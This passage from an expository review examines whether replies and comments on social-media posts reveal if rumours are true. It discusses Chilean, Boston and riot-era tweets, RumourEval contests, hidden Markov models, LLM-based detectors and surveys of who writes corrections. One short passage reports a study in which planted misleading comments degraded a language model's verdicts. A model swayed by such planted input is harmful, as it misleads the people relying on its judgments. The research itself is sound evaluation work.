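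That loss is small compared with the loss shared evidence can cause. The estimate would be far too optimistic for a thread where people follow a running count, as they did in Frey and van de Rijt's groups. It also assumes that a visible doubt changes only what people write. If the doubt also discourages believers from replying, or encourages other doubters to join in, the replies would become more alike even if hardly anyone changed their mind.

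## Observation: how people reply to true and false rumours

On real platforms, shared evidence, copying and self-selection all affect replies at the same time. Experiments can't show how they combine, so researchers have also collected posts about rumours that were later shown to be true or false.

### The Chilean earthquake of 2010

The most hopeful result comes from a study of tweets about the magnitude 8.8 earthquake that hit Chile on 27 February 2010. *Twitter under crisis* (Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo, 2010) compares tweets about confirmed news with tweets about false rumours, and a later article by the same researchers, *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media* (Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, 2013), gives the detailed counts. The researchers picked seven true reports, such as the closure of Santiago's airport, and seven false ones, such as the death of the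 artist Ricardo Arjona. They sorted the tweets by hand according to whether each affirmed, denied or questioned the report.

Of the tweets that affirmed, questioned or denied a true report, 97.1% affirmed it, 2.6% questioned it and 0.3% denied it. For false rumours, the shares were 32.3%, 13.9% and 53.8%. Tweets were therefore about 3 times as likely to affirm a true report as a false one. They were about 5.4 times as likely to question a false report as a true one, and about 156 times as likely to deny it, though that last figure rests on only four denials of true reports.

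It is tempting to multiply these ratios across all the tweets about a rumour. One of the false rumours was of looting in parts of Santiago, and it drew 218 affirmations, 20 questions and 2 denials. Multiplying the ratios gives odds of about 10⁸⁵ to 1 that the looting was real. That treats the 240 tweets as independent, but tweets about any one rumour resembled each other far more than they resembled tweets about another:

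| False rumour | Affirm | Deny | Question | Share affirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricardo Arjona has died | 24 | 12 | 8 | 55% |
| Tsunami warning in Valparaíso | 45 | 605 | 27 | 7% |
| Water tower broken in Rancagua | 62 | 38 | 20 | 52% |
| A footballer's cousin is among the victims | 44 | 34 | 2 | 55% |
| Looting in parts of Santiago | 218 | 2 | 20 | 91% |
| The ship *Huáscar* is missing | 54 | 66 | 63 | 30% |
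| Villarrica volcano is active | 55 | 79 | 76 | 26% |

The Valparaíso rumour received 605 of the 836 denials. If every rumour counts equally, the average share of denials falls from 54% to 38%. Four of the seven false rumours drew more affirmations than denials, so a reader who went with the majority would have believed them.

The share of tweets that affirm a claim is still a strong signal when we compare whole rumours instead of single tweets. More than 90% of the tweets about each true report affirmed it, and only one false rumour reached that level, so on these numbers affirmation above 90% has a likelihood ratio of about 7. In 48 of the 49 pairings of a true report with a false rumour, the true report had the higher share of affirmations (AUC 0.98).

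With only 14 rumours, the high AUC could easily change in a different sample, especially as the researchers chose the rumours by hand. They looked for important rumours that had turned out to be false, and these are easier to find if many people denied them. They also pooled tweets from four days, so some of the denials may have repeated official corrections.

The tweets weren't necessarily replies, either. Castillo and colleagues found them by searching for keywords and discarded identical retweets. Only about 20% of the 4.7 million earthquake tweets they searched were replies. Someone who independently tweeted that the airport was closed counted as affirming the report. Including such independent tweets may be why the crowd did so well on some reports. When a tsunami struck the towns of Iloca and Duao, 140 tweets affirmed it and none denied it, even though the authorities at first failed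 to acknowledge it. People on the coast could see the damage for themselves, while people who reply to a post often know only what they read in it.

### False rumours that drew mostly support

A few years later, Finn, Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2014), who made a tool for tracing stories on Twitter, proposed a more general rule in *Investigating Rumor Propagation with TwitterTrails*. They conjectured from just over 100 stories that claims are more likely to be false if they meet more scepticism and spread less.

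Their propagation score is the largest number h for which h tweets about the story have at least h retweets each. To measure scepticism, they calculate this score for tweets containing words such as "hoax" or "fake" and divide it by the score for all other tweets. One of their examples is a photo from March 2014 that seemed to show a plane in the sea off Gran Canaria. A verified emergency account confirmed that a plane had come down, then reported eight minutes later that the object was a tug boat. About an hour after the story broke, the story had a moderate propagation score of 42 and a scepticism score of 0.74.

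Many of the stories came from websites and newspaper columns that investigate hoaxes. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours false stories that journalists had noticed, but think this bias strengthens their results. The bias could also weaken them, because a false story that nobody doubts is unlikely to be collected.

They also limit the conjecture to Twitter, where a tweet denying a claim takes up as much of the screen as the claim. They point out that people on Facebook can easily miss an objection made only in a comment. By the same reasoning, the conjecture should hold less well for replies on any platform, since replies appear below the claim they dispute.

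The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 produced at least one clear exception. Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, collected 10.6 million tweets from the week of the attack and examined three false rumours:

| False rumour | Tweets spreading it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl of eight died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
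| US agents or military contractors carried out the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| The student Sunil Tripathi was a bomber | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

The story about the girl spread widely and met little scepticism, a pattern typical of true claims under the conjecture. Corrections peaked in about the same hour as the rumour, but people went on spreading the rumour after the corrections had died away.

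Part of the contrast with Chile comes from how the researchers counted. Starbird and colleagues included retweets, and the 93,353 tweets matching their search for the first rumour contained only 3,275 distinct messages. In the threads Zubiaga and colleagues studied, people retweeted denials less than any other kind of tweet, so counting every copy probably makes support look more dominant than it would among distinct messages.

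The Boston ratios show that majorities can be badly wrong, but they don't show that replies were useless for telling true rumours from false ones, because Starbird and colleagues examined no true rumours. Corrections made up 2%, 5% and 16% of the tweets that took a side on the three rumours. In Chile, denials made up only 0.4% of such tweets about true reports. If true reports from Boston drew equally few denials, even a 44-to-1 majority in favour of a rumour would have been a reason to doubt it. This comparison is rough because the two studies counted tweets differently.

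Rob Procter and colleagues sorted tweets about seven rumours from the English riots of August 2011 by whether they supported, denied or questioned the rumour. *Using Gaussian Processes for Rumour Stance Classification in Social Media* (Lukasik, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2016) gives the counts. A false rumour that rioters were gathering to attack Birmingham's Children's Hospital drew 796 supporting tweets, 487 denials and 132 questions. One denial came from someone whose girlfriend had just phoned her ward at the hospital and found no sign of trouble. A false rumour that rioters had released animals from London Zoo drew 616 supporting tweets, 129 denials and 99 questions. A true report of a fire at a Miss Selfridge shop in Manchester drew 3,150 supporting tweets, 7 questions and no denials.

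Procter and colleagues repeatedly saw the same sequence. Someone suggests that a rumour may be true, others repeat and reword it, counterclaims appear, and eventually people agree on whether to believe it. They also found that correction could be slow. Someone who reads the rumour early may therefore see almost nothing but support for it, whether the rumour is true or false.

### Reply threads before and after the truth came out

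Researchers who want to know what early readers see must separate the replies posted before a rumour's resolution, when it is publicly confirmed or debunked, from those posted afterwards. Zubiaga and colleagues did this with real reply threads about nine events. Five were breaking news: the Ferguson unrest, the Ottawa shooting, the Sydney siege, the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. The other four began as specific rumours, such as one that led some people to queue for a secret Prince concert in Toronto that never took place.

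For each event, the researchers selected widely retweeted tweets, and journalists on the team identified the ones that introduced rumours. This produced 2,695 rumour threads. The researchers drew 330 of them at random, containing 4,842 tweets, with an average of about 14 replies per thread. Crowd workers labelled each tweet's stance. The journalists also marked the tweet that settled each rumour, where they could find one.

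The score that the researchers used for support is confusing. Both the preprint and the journal version define it as the number of supporting tweets divided by the number of supporting and denying tweets together, with questions counted as denials. A score calculated this way can't be negative, yet both versions report a negative median for false rumours after resolution:

| Median support score | True rumours | False rumours |
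|---|---|---|
| Before resolution | 0.156 | 0.067 |
| After resolution | 0.021 | −0.072 |

The formula doesn't fit the positive scores either. A score of 0.156 would mean that denials outnumbered support by more than five to one, but the researchers say that support was more common. They probably subtracted denials from support before dividing. If they then divided by the number of tweets that took a side, the scores before resolution correspond to about 58% support for true rumours and 53% for false ones. If they divided by all tweets, including comments, the gap in support between true and false rumours was wider.

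Whatever the exact formula, true rumours scored statistically significantly higher than false ones before resolution (p = 0.02). The test result implies an AUC of roughly 0.65. If the scores of true and false rumours follow bell curves of equal width, a score above the midpoint between them has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. That would raise the probability that a rumour is true from 70%, the base rate in this collection, to about 78%.

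Zubiaga and colleagues conclude that collective judgment may not be enough to tell whether a rumour is true before it is resolved, and an AUC of 0.65 supports that. People tended to support both true and false rumours, but their replies still carried some information about which were true.

After resolution, the gap between true and false rumours was about as large as before, but there were fewer rumours to compare and the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Support fell for both kinds. The researchers suggest that people who accept a confirmation see no need to repeat it, while the remaining sceptics keep posting. Denials outnumbered support only for false rumours that had already been debunked. Someone who arrives late to a thread full of denials may therefore be able to infer that a debunking exists somewhere, but early readers of the same thread would not have had that help.

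False rumours also took much longer to resolve, with a median of more than 14 hours compared with about 2 for true ones. Most of the true rumours that were resolved took less than five hours, while many false ones were still unresolved after ten. A rumour that nobody has confirmed by then deserves more suspicion than a new one, but it is hard to say how much more because the figures leave out rumours for which the journalists found no tweet that settled them. The delay also gives false rumours more time to collect support while almost nobody contradicts them.

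Whether tweets offered evidence and how certain they sounded gave readers almost no help in telling true rumours from false ones. Before the rumours were resolved, a median of 89% of the tweets that took a side on false rumours offered some kind of evidence, compared with 85% for true rumours. The tweets about false rumours also sounded no less certain. Even hearsay counted as evidence, so a reader has to check how good the evidence is.

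The reputation of the people taking sides didn't help much either. Accounts with many more followers than accounts they followed, most of them news organisations, tended to support rumours whether they were true or false. People who denied rumours had relatively fewer followers. *Angry but Accurate* (Choi, 2026) found the opposite in 264,737 tweets about false Covid claims, where opponents had older accounts and more followers. Timing may explain the difference, because news organisations often pass on unconfirmed reports during a breaking story, whereas many false Covid claims circulated long after there was good evidence against them. Choi also found that tweets opposing the false claims were slightly angrier, so an angry tone is a poor reason to dismiss a denial.

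### Comments on fact-checked claims

The Twitter threads covered only nine events. Jiang, Metzger and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and Measuring Expressed (Dis)belief in (Mis)information*, studied 2.6 million comments on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter about 5,303 claims that the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact had rated. They trained a language model on 6,809 hand-labelled tweets, then used it to estimate how many comments expressed belief or disbelief. To avoid measuring the effect of the fact-checks, they first looked only at comments posted before the relevant fact-check.

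| Rating of the claim | Comments expressing belief | Comments expressing disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| True | 26% | 12% |
| Mixed | 21% | 14% |
| False | 20% | 15% |

A comment expressing belief was thus only 1.3 times as likely under a true claim as under a false one, and a comment expressing disbelief was 1.25 times as likely under a false claim as under a true one. Even if comments were independent, a set of 100 in the proportions typical of a true claim would be only about 3.4 times as likely under a true claim as under a false one.

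The real evidence is weaker still, because claims differ greatly in how much belief they attract. Among the 18 claims in the hand-labelled set, the share of comments expressing belief ranged from 3% to 91%, and the share expressing disbelief from 0% to 62%. If the larger collection varied as much, either share alone would distinguish true claims from false ones with an AUC of only about 0.55.

The gap was much smaller than in Chile, probably in part because of the choice of claims. Fact-checkers tend to rate claims that someone has disputed, so the true claims in their archives are likely to have drawn more doubt than most true news. In Chile, nobody had much reason to dispute that an airport had closed after a huge earthquake. The fact-checked claims were also mostly political, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that many people reject whatever the other side says. The software's mistakes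 may have narrowed the gap further.

As a false claim aged, the share of comments expressing disbelief rose by only about 0.001 percentage points a day, or less than half a point a year. After a fact-check appeared, that share rose by 5 points, more than the 3-point difference between true and false claims before the fact-check. Jiang and colleagues note that the fact-check may have changed people's minds or attracted different commenters.

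More recent research on X examines comments that give reasons, which seem more promising than bare disbelief. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), Zhang, Shi and colleagues analysed 2.2 million comments on 1,841 posts that users had flagged as misleading through Community Notes, X's crowd-written fact-checks. They counted a comment as fact-checking if it disputed the post and offered reasoning or evidence, so "fake news!" alone didn't qualify. Their software classified 15.1% of the comments as fact-checking. The first such comment typically appeared within 6 minutes of the post, while the first note took a median of 9.7 hours.

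These figures probably make the crowd look faster and more discerning than it was. In a test on 100 comments, the software was right about 91% of the time and flagged 18 comments where people had flagged 15, which implies about 6 false alarms among the 85 comments people hadn't flagged. The misleading posts averaged about 1,200 comments each, so the software would sometimes have flagged an early comment as a fact-check even if nobody had written one.

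Posts with a displayed note drew significantly more fact-checking comments than posts without one. This suggests that replies do carry information about whether a post is true, though nobody had established that the posts without a note were true. The number of fact-checking comments also varied with the kind of error, with more on posts that lacked important context and fewer on posts with plain factual errors.

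On X, people often reply to a post by asking Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether the post is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true.

How strongly a question counts as evidence against a post depends on the base rate. If 90% of comparable posts were true, a question would lower the probability that the post is true from 90% to 51%, a likelihood ratio of about 8.5 to 1 against it. If only half were true, a question would be almost no evidence either way. Nobody has measured the base rate for posts that drew no questions, so the likelihood ratio remains unknown.

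Grok's verdicts are also an imperfect measure of truth. Wack and Warren cite earlier research in which the Grok-3 model agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). In their own check, a second AI system agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Still, unless Grok mistook false posts for true ones much more often than the reverse, a large share of the questioned posts must have been true.

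### The Killian documents and the Boston suspect

Averages like these can hide a single reply that matters more than all the rest. In September 2004 the American network CBS broadcast a report based on memos that criticised George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard. The memos were attributed to Jerry Killian, his late commander there. Within hours, a commenter on Free Republic, a conservative forum, objected that the memos used a proportionally spaced typeface, in which an "i" takes up less room than an "m". He argued that typewriters of the early 1970s didn't produce such text.

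Bloggers spread the objection the next day, and one of them retyped a memo in Microsoft Word and got a nearly identical page. Less than two weeks after the broadcast, CBS admitted it could not vouch for the documents. The commenter had overstated his case, since some typewriters of the period did have proportional spacing, but he had pointed to something others could test. A count of opinions on the forum would have been almost worthless as evidence, because its members would probably have rejected damaging memos about Bush whether or not they were genuine.

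In the search for the Boston bombers, the crowd had nothing so easy to test. On the evening of 18 April 2013, the FBI released grainy pictures of two suspects and asked the public to help identify them. Within hours, several Twitter users said that one suspect looked like Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student who had been missing for a month. One of these users had been at school with him. Reddit users then discussed the supposed connection.

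Until about two in the morning, people posted only one to three tweets a minute linking Tripathi to the attack, most of them speculative. Then some users falsely claimed that the Boston police had named him over their radio. Tweets spreading the rumour jumped from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690, and some established news outlets joined in. Many of these tweets repeated the same false report, so they added little evidence for it.

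The 5-to-1 ratio for the rumour about Tripathi, who had died weeks before the bombing, makes the crowd look more sceptical than it was that night. Starbird and colleagues report that people kept posting corrections long after the rumour had faded, as they discussed what they had learned from it. Corrections had begun to overtake the rumour before the FBI and news outlets named the real suspects early that morning, but gaps in the data make it impossible to tell how far the crowd would have corrected itself without that news.

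## Prediction tests: judging a claim from its replies alone

Patterns in the replies to past rumours that proved true or false may not hold for new ones. In a prediction test, researchers use a program to derive a rule from threads with known outcomes, then test the rule on threads whose outcomes they have withheld from the program. Usually, a person or a program first labels each reply's stance, and a separate program then uses those labels to predict whether the claim is true.

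The withheld threads should be about news events that the training threads don't cover. Threads about one event often discuss the same rumour, so a program trained on some of them can judge the rest by recognising the rumour, without learning anything about how people reply to false claims. Researchers usually guard against this by training the program on every event but one, testing it on that one, and repeating until each event has been used for testing.

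Most of these studies report a score called F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the rumours called true that really are true, and recall is the share of the true rumours that the program calls true. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 80 rumours are true and a program calls 50 true, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 0.8, its recall 0.5 and its F1 0.62. F1 doesn't directly count false rumours correctly identified, so a program can score well by calling everything true. Its F1 would be 0.67 if half the rumours were true and 0.82 if 70% were. Macro-F1 reduces this problem by averaging separate F1 scores for each possible verdict. A program that always answers "true" then gets zero for the verdict "false", so its average is at most 0.5.

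### The RumourEval contests

The first RumourEval contest, in 2017, asked teams to label stances and, in a separate task, to predict whether rumours were true. Five teams entered the main version of the prediction task. The best two were each right on 15 of the 28 test threads, a score of 0.536. Derczynski and colleagues report that always giving the most common verdict would have scored 0.571. That baseline is puzzling, because the most common verdict in the test set was "false", which applied to only 12 of the 28 threads, or 43%. With so few threads, the scores have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

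The contest also provides very little evidence about replies, because only one of the five teams used them (Gorrell, Kochkina and colleagues, 2019, *RumourEval 2019*). That team's program used the percentages of replies that supported, denied and questioned the rumour, along with features of the opening post, and tied for first place.

For the second contest, in 2019, the organisers added Reddit threads and tweets about natural disasters. The test set had 31 true rumours, 40 false ones and 10 unverified. The organisers switched the scoring from accuracy to macro-F1, because programs had been able to score well on accuracy by ignoring the rarer categories.

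| Entry in 2019 | Macro-F1 for truth |
|---|---|
| Winner (eventAI) | 0.577 |
| Organisers' own neural network | 0.336 |
| Organisers' copy of the 2017 program that used reply percentages | 0.309 |
| Second-ranked team | 0.286 |
| Always the commonest verdict | 0.224 |

The winning program, described in *eventAI at SemEval-2019 Task 7* (Li, Zhang and Si, 2019), did far better than any other, but it used more than the replies. It combined the content of posts with the credibility of users and the way the rumour spread. It also compared opening posts for similarities, which could help it give the same verdict to several posts about one story.

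Some of the 2019 threads also discussed old conspiracy theories rather than breaking news, and the organisers found the Reddit rumours partly by searching debunking forums. People who reply to such threads can look up the answer, so their stances may repeat a published verdict.

Labelling the stances was also difficult. The best program in 2017 got 78.4% of stances right, but labelling every post a comment would have got 74.1% right. Lillie, Middelboe and Derczynski, in *Joint Rumour Stance and Veracity*, note that the winning program could not pick out denials, which are rare but often the most informative replies. *Measuring What Counts* re-evaluated the entries to both contests and found that neither accuracy nor macro-F1 is a robust measure when the four stances differ so much in frequency. Better stance labels did not bring better verdicts either. The team with the best stance labels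 in 2019 came fourth at predicting truth, with a macro-F1 of 0.253.

### Reading the stances in order

Dungs, Aker and colleagues (2018) got a much more encouraging result in *Can Rumour Stance Alone Predict Veracity?* They ignored what people wrote and kept only the sequence of stances, such as support, comment, deny, comment. They thought stances towards true and false rumours develop differently over time, even if the totals for each stance end up similar.

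They used hidden Markov models, which treat a sequence as the output of a process that moves between a few unseen states. Each state has its own probabilities of producing the four stances and of moving to the other states. Suppose a model starts in an accepting state, where 80% of replies support the rumour and 20% deny it. After each reply, it has a 50% chance of switching permanently to a doubting state, where the percentages are reversed. Counting stances would not distinguish "support, support, deny, deny" from "deny, deny, support, support", but this model produces the first with a probability of 17% and the second with a probability of 0.8%.

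The method has four steps:

1. Take the stance sequences of the true rumours in four events, and adjust one model's probabilities until it makes those sequences as likely as possible.
2. Do the same with a second model for the false rumours.
3. For each rumour in the fifth event, calculate how probable its sequence is under each model.
4. Choose the verdict whose model makes the sequence more probable.

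Dividing one probability by the other gives a likelihood ratio, and the program labels the claim true whenever its estimate of that ratio is above 1. It does not use the base rate. A model with a single hidden state would multiply one ratio for each reply, as if the replies were independent. Extra states let the model represent some of the dependence between replies.

In a second version, the models also used the time between the start of the rumour and each reply. Dungs and colleagues compared both versions with an ordinary classifier that used 33 features of the posts and their authors, and with the same classifier after they had added the percentages of the four stances. They tested all four on 173 rumours from five of the events that Zubiaga and colleagues had collected. The published precision and recall imply the following counts:

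| Method | Rumours called true | Correctly | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 60 | 39 | 0.553 | 64% |
| Ordinary classifier with stance percentages | 59 | 39 | 0.557 | 64% |
| Hidden Markov models, stances only | 83 | 62 | 0.756 | 77% |
| Hidden Markov models, stances and times | 113 | 78 | 0.804 | 78% |
| Always "true" | 173 | 81 | 0.638 | 47% |

Adding stance percentages to the ordinary classifier reduced its total number of mistakes by one. The hidden Markov models did much better. A verdict of "true" from the version without times has a likelihood ratio of about 3.4, which would raise the probability that a rumour is true from 50% to 77%.

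Dungs and colleagues conclude that the order of the stances carries information that the percentages miss. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the ordinary classifier also used 33 other features and had fewer than 173 rumours to learn from, so it may have made poor use of the percentages. Lillie and colleagues ran a more direct comparison on threads from the same collection. They checked whether a thread's percentages of the four stances were closer to the average for true rumours or for false ones. Depending on how they divided the threads, this method had a macro-F1 of 0.54 to 0.58, and a hidden Markov model had 0.54 to 0.59. Adding posting times lowered the model's scores to between 0.45 and 0.52, though Lillie and colleagues represented time differently from Dungs and colleagues, and here they counted unverified rumours as true.

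### Scores that need no replies

Calling all 173 rumours true, as in the last row of the table, would give an F1 of 0.638. This is higher than the F1 of either version of the ordinary classifier, although it would be right much less often. The hidden Markov models should therefore be compared with 0.638 as well as with the classifiers' 0.55, and they score higher than both.

F1 can also barely change when verdicts become less informative. When a program labelled the stances instead of people, the F1 of the version without times fell only from 0.756 to 0.738, so Dungs and colleagues regard the method as practical. But with the program's labels, that version called 114 rumours true and was wrong about 42 of them, up from 21 with human labels. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 71%, and the likelihood ratio of a "true" verdict fell from 3.4 to about 1.9. The loss could be larger on new events, since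 the stance labeller came from the 2017 contest, whose training threads largely overlapped with these.

In the original paper, the method called "majority-vote" seems to give every rumour the most common verdict from the training events, without using the replies. If so, its F1 of 0.035 is not evidence against counting replies. Its precision of 0.059 and recall of 0.025 mean that it labelled 34 rumours true and was right about 2. The Ferguson unrest has exactly 34 rumours in the data, of which 2 are true. It is also the only test event for which most rumours in the four training events are true.

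The results also vary widely between events. The version without times was right about 45 of the 46 rumours from Ferguson and the Germanwings crash, including all 4 true ones. On the 127 rumours from the other three events, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "true". Its F1 on those three events works out at 0.75, slightly below the 0.755 for always answering "true", and the likelihood ratio of a "true" verdict was only 1.9. The version with times had an F1 of 0.82 on the same three events.

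The strong results on Ferguson may partly reflect which rumours were counted as false. Dungs and colleagues list 92 false rumours, 32 of them from Ferguson, but the collection with hand-labelled stances contains only 68 false threads. In *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*, which draws on the same project's threads, Ferguson and one other event together have only three false threads with 15 or more replies. Dungs and colleagues therefore probably counted unresolved rumours as false. If so, their program was partly separating confirmed rumours from unconfirmed ones, which is less useful to a reader who wants to know whether an unconfirmed rumour is true.

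### Replies written after the answer was known

Another weakness of testing on complete threads is that they can include replies posted after the rumour was resolved. A program that learns from these replies may be detecting the announcement that settled the rumour. Dungs and colleagues didn't cut the threads off at resolution. The organisers of the 2017 contest forbade outside material from after the resolution but left all the replies in.

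We don't know how much this helped the hidden Markov models. Half of the collection's true rumours with a known resolution were settled within about two hours, so later replies could easily have come after the news. Posting times could also be a clue if discussion fades sooner once a rumour has been confirmed. Of the 12 rumours that only the version with posting times got right, 9 were true and had one to three supporting replies each, so that version must have relied on something other than many supporting replies.

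Dungs and colleagues also tested the models on the beginning of each thread:

| Tweets used for the verdict | F1, stances only | F1, stances and times |
|---|---|---|
| All (median 18) | 0.756 | 0.804 |
| First 10 | 0.658 | 0.642 |
| First 5 | 0.524 | 0.618 |

The scores on the first ten tweets still beat the ordinary classifier, as the paper points out. But the classifier's 0.553 is a low score to beat, and both ten-tweet scores are almost the same as the 0.638 for always answering "true", so they are little evidence of an early signal. They don't rule one out, because a program that calls about half the rumours true can reach 0.658 only by choosing better than chance. The paper gives no precision or recall for the shortened threads, so we can't tell whether the program did that or answered "true" nearly every time.

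The drop could mean that the models had relied on late replies, or that ten stances contain less information than eighteen. Researchers would have to compare equally long stretches of replies from before and after resolution to separate the two explanations.

### The first fifteen replies

In October 2026, Gupta, Gorle and colleagues reported a larger test of early replies in *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*. They used only the first 15 replies in each of 563 threads from six events, 414 about true rumours and 149 about false ones. The fifteenth reply typically arrived 29 minutes after the opening post, and within an hour in 72% of threads, so most of these replies probably came before the rumour was resolved.

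Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, labelled each reply in nine ways. The labels covered the reply's stance towards the claim and towards the previous comment, what the reply was doing (asking or joking, for example), several aspects of its emotion, and whether it was accurate. The researchers left the accuracy labels out of their main test because these could reflect the language model's own judgement of the rumour. They trained a simple classifier on some events and tested it on the others.

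| What the classifier used | Number of features | AUC on unseen events |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and shape of the thread | 8 | 0.539 |
| Shares of each stance, act and emotion | 94 | 0.538 |
| Variety of responses, and which followed which | 1,113 | 0.460 |
| All of these, with two measures of vocabulary | 1,217 | 0.492 |

What people said in their replies was therefore no more useful for judging a claim than how quickly they replied and how the thread branched. If the scores for true and false rumours follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.538 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 for a score above the midpoint. In this collection, where 73.5% of the threads were about true rumours, such a score would raise the probability that a rumour was true to about 76%.

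Gupta and colleagues describe this as a ranking signal that carries over between events, but they give no confidence intervals for these AUCs. By the usual formula, the margin of error for 563 independent threads would be about 0.05, which puts 0.5 well within the range. The true margin is wider, because many threads concern the same few events. The combined set's score also varied from 0.426 on Germanwings to 0.568 on the Sydney siege. (It reached 0.857 on a fold that contained only ten threads.)

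The same paper shows how easily such a test can look successful. The researchers searched 1,094 features for the ten that best separated true from false rumours in all 563 threads, then measured the separation on those same threads. The averages of the two groups were 0.83 standard deviations apart, which would correspond to an AUC of about 0.72, far better than the classifiers achieved on unseen events. But about 55 of the 1,094 features would look statistically significant by chance even if none were related to truth. Gupta and colleagues say that the 0.83 only describes the sample.

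Including the accuracy labels raised the AUC for the shares of each response from 0.538 to 0.562. This gain may not come from the crowd, because the language model was built years after these events, and its training data may have included the outcomes of some of the rumours.

The near-chance result doesn't fully contradict the earlier finding from hand-labelled threads, where support in replies before a rumour was resolved separated true from false rumours with an AUC of roughly 0.65. That figure could be too high, because it came from one simple score measured on the same threads in which the researchers found the gap. The new figure could be too low, because a classifier with 94 features and few events to learn from may miss a weak pattern in one feature.

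Errors in Qwen's labels would also weaken any signal. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), a comparison of programs that label Reddit replies to misinformation, finds that language models without special training do worse than smaller models trained for the task. Most of the gap comes from replies that express belief, often only implicitly. If Qwen had the same difficulty, it would have missed many of the supporting replies that the earlier finding depended on. Nobody checked its labels against human ones, so we can't say how much of the signal was lost.

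### From English tweets to Danish Reddit

If people everywhere react to false claims in similar ways, a program that uses only the stances of replies should work in languages it wasn't trained on. Lillie and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training hidden Markov models on the English and German Twitter threads and applying them to Danish Reddit discussions. They report an accuracy of 0.88 and take this as a sign that conversations about true and false claims have something in common across languages.

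The Danish collection has 3,007 hand-labelled posts but only 16 rumours. Three are true, three are false and ten are unverified, and in this test the researchers counted the unverified ones as false. An accuracy of 0.88 means the program classified 14 of the 16 correctly, one more than it would have by always answering "false". The published macro-F1 of 0.71 is possible only if the program correctly labelled one rumour true and missed the other two true ones, so the evidence that the method carries over to another language is one correctly labelled Danish rumour.

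The researchers also divided the discussions into 596 branches, each running from the opening post down to a final reply, and judged each branch separately. Accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for comparing stance percentages. Using branches makes the sample look much larger than it is, because they come from only 16 rumours, and branches of the same discussion share a verdict and often some comments.

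Results were worse when Lillie and colleagues counted unverified rumours as true. They took this to suggest that people discuss unverified rumours much as they discuss false ones. If so, a program of this kind would be most likely to reject a true rumour before anyone had confirmed it, which is when readers most need help.

### What comments add for language models

Recent programs use the text of the comments instead of stance labels. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Cognition and Emotion*, built one that combines a post's text and picture with up to 15 real comments and others that GPT-4o wrote as different kinds of reader. It was 89.8% accurate on Twitter threads from the same project as the threads Dungs and colleagues used, and 90.6% accurate on stories from PolitiFact. Without the comments, its accuracy fell by 3.0 and 4.7 percentage points.

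The first of these figures measures how well the program recognised rumours, not how well it told true claims from false ones. Wang and colleagues describe their Twitter data as 1,972 fake and 3,830 true news items. *ISBC* (2026), a paper on representing texts as short codes, gives the same two numbers for the same five events, but as rumours and posts that were not rumours. Of the 1,972 rumours, 1,008 turned out to be true, 393 were false and 571 remained unverified, so just over half of the "fake" items were true. Comments may well help a program recognise rumours, since people reply differently to an unconfirmed report than to established news, but this result doesn't show whether they help it tell true rumours from false ones. Wang and colleagues also split the threads at random, so the program could have seen other threads about the same rumours during training.

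The PolitiFact result is closer to the question, but GPT-4o wrote some of the comments. *Collaboration and Controversy Among Experts* (2025), which trains a program to write comments for detecting rumours early, found that the program's comments led to better verdicts than real ones in most settings. Comments can therefore improve a verdict even when no crowd wrote them, perhaps because the model adds knowledge or spells out doubts about the post. None of these experiments isolates the crowd's own contribution. To do that, researchers would have to give a program the same claims with and without genuine replies, all written before the claim was resolved, and test it on events it wasn't trained on.

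Replies can also make a language model's verdicts worse. In *CogniDir*, Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave several models posts from the 2019 RumourEval data together with their comments. The best general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-32B, had a macro-F1 of 0.553, which fell to 0.343 after the researchers planted misleading comments. Always answering "real" would have scored about 0.41 on the 55 test posts, higher than the model scored with the planted comments.

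## Surveys and platform data: who writes the replies and which ones are seen

In the prediction tests, researchers used replies as they found them. But people choose whether to reply, and platforms choose which replies to put first, so the views someone sees under a post can differ a good deal from those of its readers as a whole.

### Who says they correct false posts

In February 2023, Stöckel and colleagues asked nearly 3,800 people in Germany, matched to the population by age, gender, education and region, what they do when they see false information on social media. The most common reaction was to ignore it, which 61% said they do often or most of the time. Fewer said they often unfollow or unfriend whoever posted it (48%), report it to the platform (26%) or write a comment saying what was wrong (21%).

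That fifth was not a random sample of the rest:

| Group | Often write corrections |
|---|---|
| Lowest score for cognitive reflection | 25% |
| Highest scores for cognitive reflection | 16% |
| Weakest anti-expert views | 16% |
| Middling anti-expert views | 20% |
| Strongest anti-expert views | 42% |

People with more cognitive reflection, the tendency to override a wrong first intuition, are usually better at telling true news from false, but they correct others less often. Judging by the published percentages, people with the strongest anti-expert views made up roughly a sixth of the sample but about a third of the frequent correctors. Education made no difference. Even among people who doubted their ability to correct false information, 15% said they often do it.

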